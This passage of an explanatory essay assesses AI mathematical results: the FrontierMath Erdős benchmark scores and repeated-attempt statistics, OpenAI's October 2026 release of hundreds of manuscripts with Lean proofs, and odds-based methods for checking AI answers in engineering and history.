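Adamczewski and Bloom designed their benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, in response to this list. Bloom runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, 652 of which were open in August 2026. He chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially difficult and interesting, each important enough that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It runs in a published harness without human guidance.

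Fixing the list in advance means every failure counts. Allowing disproofs also lets a model succeed on a false conjecture. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the problems in its earlier benchmark, which asked models to find particular objects, are impossible because no such object exists.

The format does little to address the fourth weakness. A model cannot have memorized a solution that nobody had found, but it may still solve the problem by slightly changing a published method. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that even a famous problem might be solved this way, and that experts may need time to tell a new idea from a reworked old one.

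In the first results, published on September 1, 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none. At $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate, each solution costs about $10,000.

Astra also disproved a third conjecture in this run, but the harness had calculated the attempt's cost using another model's lower prices. At Astra's real prices the attempt cost $405, which was over budget, so it didn't count.

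A difference of two problems could easily be luck. If another model had a 3% chance of solving each problem, it would score zero about 13% of the time. Epoch AI's extra attempts with Astra help gauge the role of luck, although the attempts varied in budget and setup. The last two columns show how often at least one attempt succeeded, and how often both did, across all possible pairs of attempts at a problem.

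| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | At least one of two | Both of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | 83% | 17% |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | 67% | 0% |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | 67% | 0% |

For *c* successes in *n* attempts, the estimates for any *k* are

$$\text{at least one} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{all} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

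where the brackets count the ways of choosing *k* attempts. Problems 74 and 126 were the two that Astra solved in the official run, and it solved them every time, so its lead was probably not just luck.

These numbers are rough. A model with a true success rate of 61% would succeed in all six attempts about 5% of the time. The last two rows also probably overstate the model's success rate, because a problem appears in the table only if at least one attempt worked. If the true rate on problem 571 were 10%, the table could not show a rate below one in three.

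Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on these five problems and in none of 172 attempts on 56 others. If success had been equally likely on every problem, the 14 successes would probably have been spread over about a dozen problems. Astra could solve a few problems reliably, a few occasionally, and most not at all within these budgets, so the 3% isn't its chance of solving each problem. More attempts did find more solutions, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

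The scores may also understate Astra's mathematical ability, since it had to write each proof in Lean within the same budget. Errors in the formal statements could affect the results too. Epoch AI had AI write 18 of the 68 statements, and although Bloom reviewed them, Epoch AI was still seeking further expert review when it published the scores.

By October 29, 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page. That is a quarter of the list in under three months, whereas Bloom had estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber. Many of the 17 solutions came from a single release by OpenAI. The 25% counts solutions from anyone at any cost, so it isn't a score for any model. Later models may also learn some of the answers in training, so Epoch AI plans to drop problems that people or AI solved before a model's training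 data ended.

### OpenAI's October 2026 release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced that the company was also publishing many Lean proofs, ten summaries of the model's reasoning and statistics on the problems attempted. Unlike in August, there was now a figure for the failures. OpenAI said the model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to the Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026).

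The success rate depends on what counts as a success. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%, and that 42% came with a complete Lean proof.

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution, by OpenAI's account | about 234 | 5.9% |
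| A result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

The last row is the least certain. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Verge, gives 300 formalized results out of 719 manuscripts, also 42%. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) gives 162 manuscripts out of 722, or 22%. But 162 would be 44% of the 372 groups, so the 162 may be groups rather than manuscripts. OpenAI was also adding proofs and revising papers, which would have changed the totals.

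The results with Lean proofs of the right statements are proved, regardless of how OpenAI released them. In one of them, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the function's definition from Lean's standard library, so it is unlikely to mean something else.

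As of October 10, Leech and colleagues had found no confirmation that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems. Readers also need to know which theorem a Lean file covers. The catalogue in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) marks whole groups as having a Lean formalization, but one group can contain several papers. The group on the Unique Games Conjecture, for instance, includes a proof of the conjecture and separate papers that directly prove some of its consequences.

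The rest of the release deserves the same caution as any long new proof. Fortnow quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Signal Desk reports that within two days OpenAI had removed three papers over a sign error and revised more than a dozen others. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal at the frontier of mathematics, and three withdrawals is a small number. But it is only a minimum, because nobody could read 722 manuscripts in two days.

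Some of these papers depend on one another. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. The 62-page answer relies on two other new results from the release that nobody had confirmed by October 10. If each of the three papers independently had a 90% chance of being correct, the whole argument would have a 73% chance. A Lean proof of the final theorem that assumed nothing unproved would remove this problem.

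The release is less informative about the model's reliability. OpenAI says most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem used 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars. The new results therefore probably owe much less to the harness.

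A result can come from a single prompt even if OpenAI submitted that prompt many times. If the model had one attempt at each problem, its success rate per attempt was 9.3%. If it had ten attempts at each, and the problems were equally hard, a success rate of about 1% per attempt would have produced the same total. The average cost, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, is also ambiguous, because an average for the published results may not include the computing used on failures.

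A single prompt can also contain large hints. The cycle double cover prompt was a single message, but it told the agents to assume that a proof existed. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, the same ten for which it summarized the reasoning. For the other 362, readers can't tell whether the prompt contained only the problem or also suggested how to solve it. If OpenAI picked the ten results because they were interesting or clear, their prompts may not be typical.

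Outsiders had no access to the model at the time, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so they could check a proof but not resubmit the problem, reword it or remove a hint. A mathematician can therefore use the theorem about the zeta function with confidence and still have little idea how often the same model would succeed on a new problem in the same field. The best available guess is below one in ten, if the new problem is like the 4,000 and the mathematician prompts the model as OpenAI did.

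### Fields without a formal checker

In engineering, medicine or history, the reliability of the source matters more, because it is the starting point for judging the answer. In the engineer's test, the model diagnosed two of ten unusual faults correctly. So before anyone checks its worn-bearing diagnosis, the chance that it is right is roughly 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. That figure is very uncertain because it comes from only ten cases, but it is a better starting point than how confident the model's explanation sounds.

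Each check multiplies the odds by the ratio of *s* to *f*. Suppose a vibration test comes out positive for 90% of worn bearings and 10% of sound ones. A positive result multiplies the odds that a bearing is worn by nine, which raises the probability from 20% to 69%. A positive temperature test with the same error rates would raise it further to 95% if its errors were independent of the first test's. If both tests use the same faulty sensor, the second adds very little evidence.

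Asking the model to check its own answer is usually a much weaker test, because whatever misled it the first time may mislead it again. If it approves 95% of its right diagnoses and 80% of its wrong ones, its approval raises the probability that a diagnosis is right from 20% to only 23%.

The engineer can also ask the model for a prediction that would be surprising if the diagnosis were wrong. For a worn bearing, the model might predict that the noise will disappear when the machine runs at half speed. The engineer should write the prediction down before testing it, since almost any reading can seem to fit a diagnosis afterwards.

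Some answers can't be tested by measurement. A historian who asks a model to date an anonymous letter may never know for certain whether the date is right. Expert review is then the main check, and its quality can be measured. The historian could mix the model's answer with several plausible ones that contain known mistakes, and give them to colleagues who don't know where each came from, much as First Proof hid the authorship of proofs from its referees. If the colleagues accept two of ten flawed answers, *f* is about 20%. The flawed answers should be as well written as the model's. Otherwise the colleagues might reject them for clumsy prose, and the historian would overestimate how well they spot mistakes in fluent answers.

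Tao observes that human authors tend to leave signs of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down. AI writing can leave these out, so that the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. A reviewer might therefore start by finding the claim that the conclusion most depends on. For example, if a model dates a letter to 1790 because of its watermark, a historian should look up the watermark in the catalogue the model cites before reading more about the handwriting.

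A result needs more checking when a mistake would have worse consequences. At 69%, the engineer could reasonably replace a cheap bearing to see whether the fault goes away, but 69% would be a poor reason to stop production for a week, particularly if a temperature test takes ten minutes.
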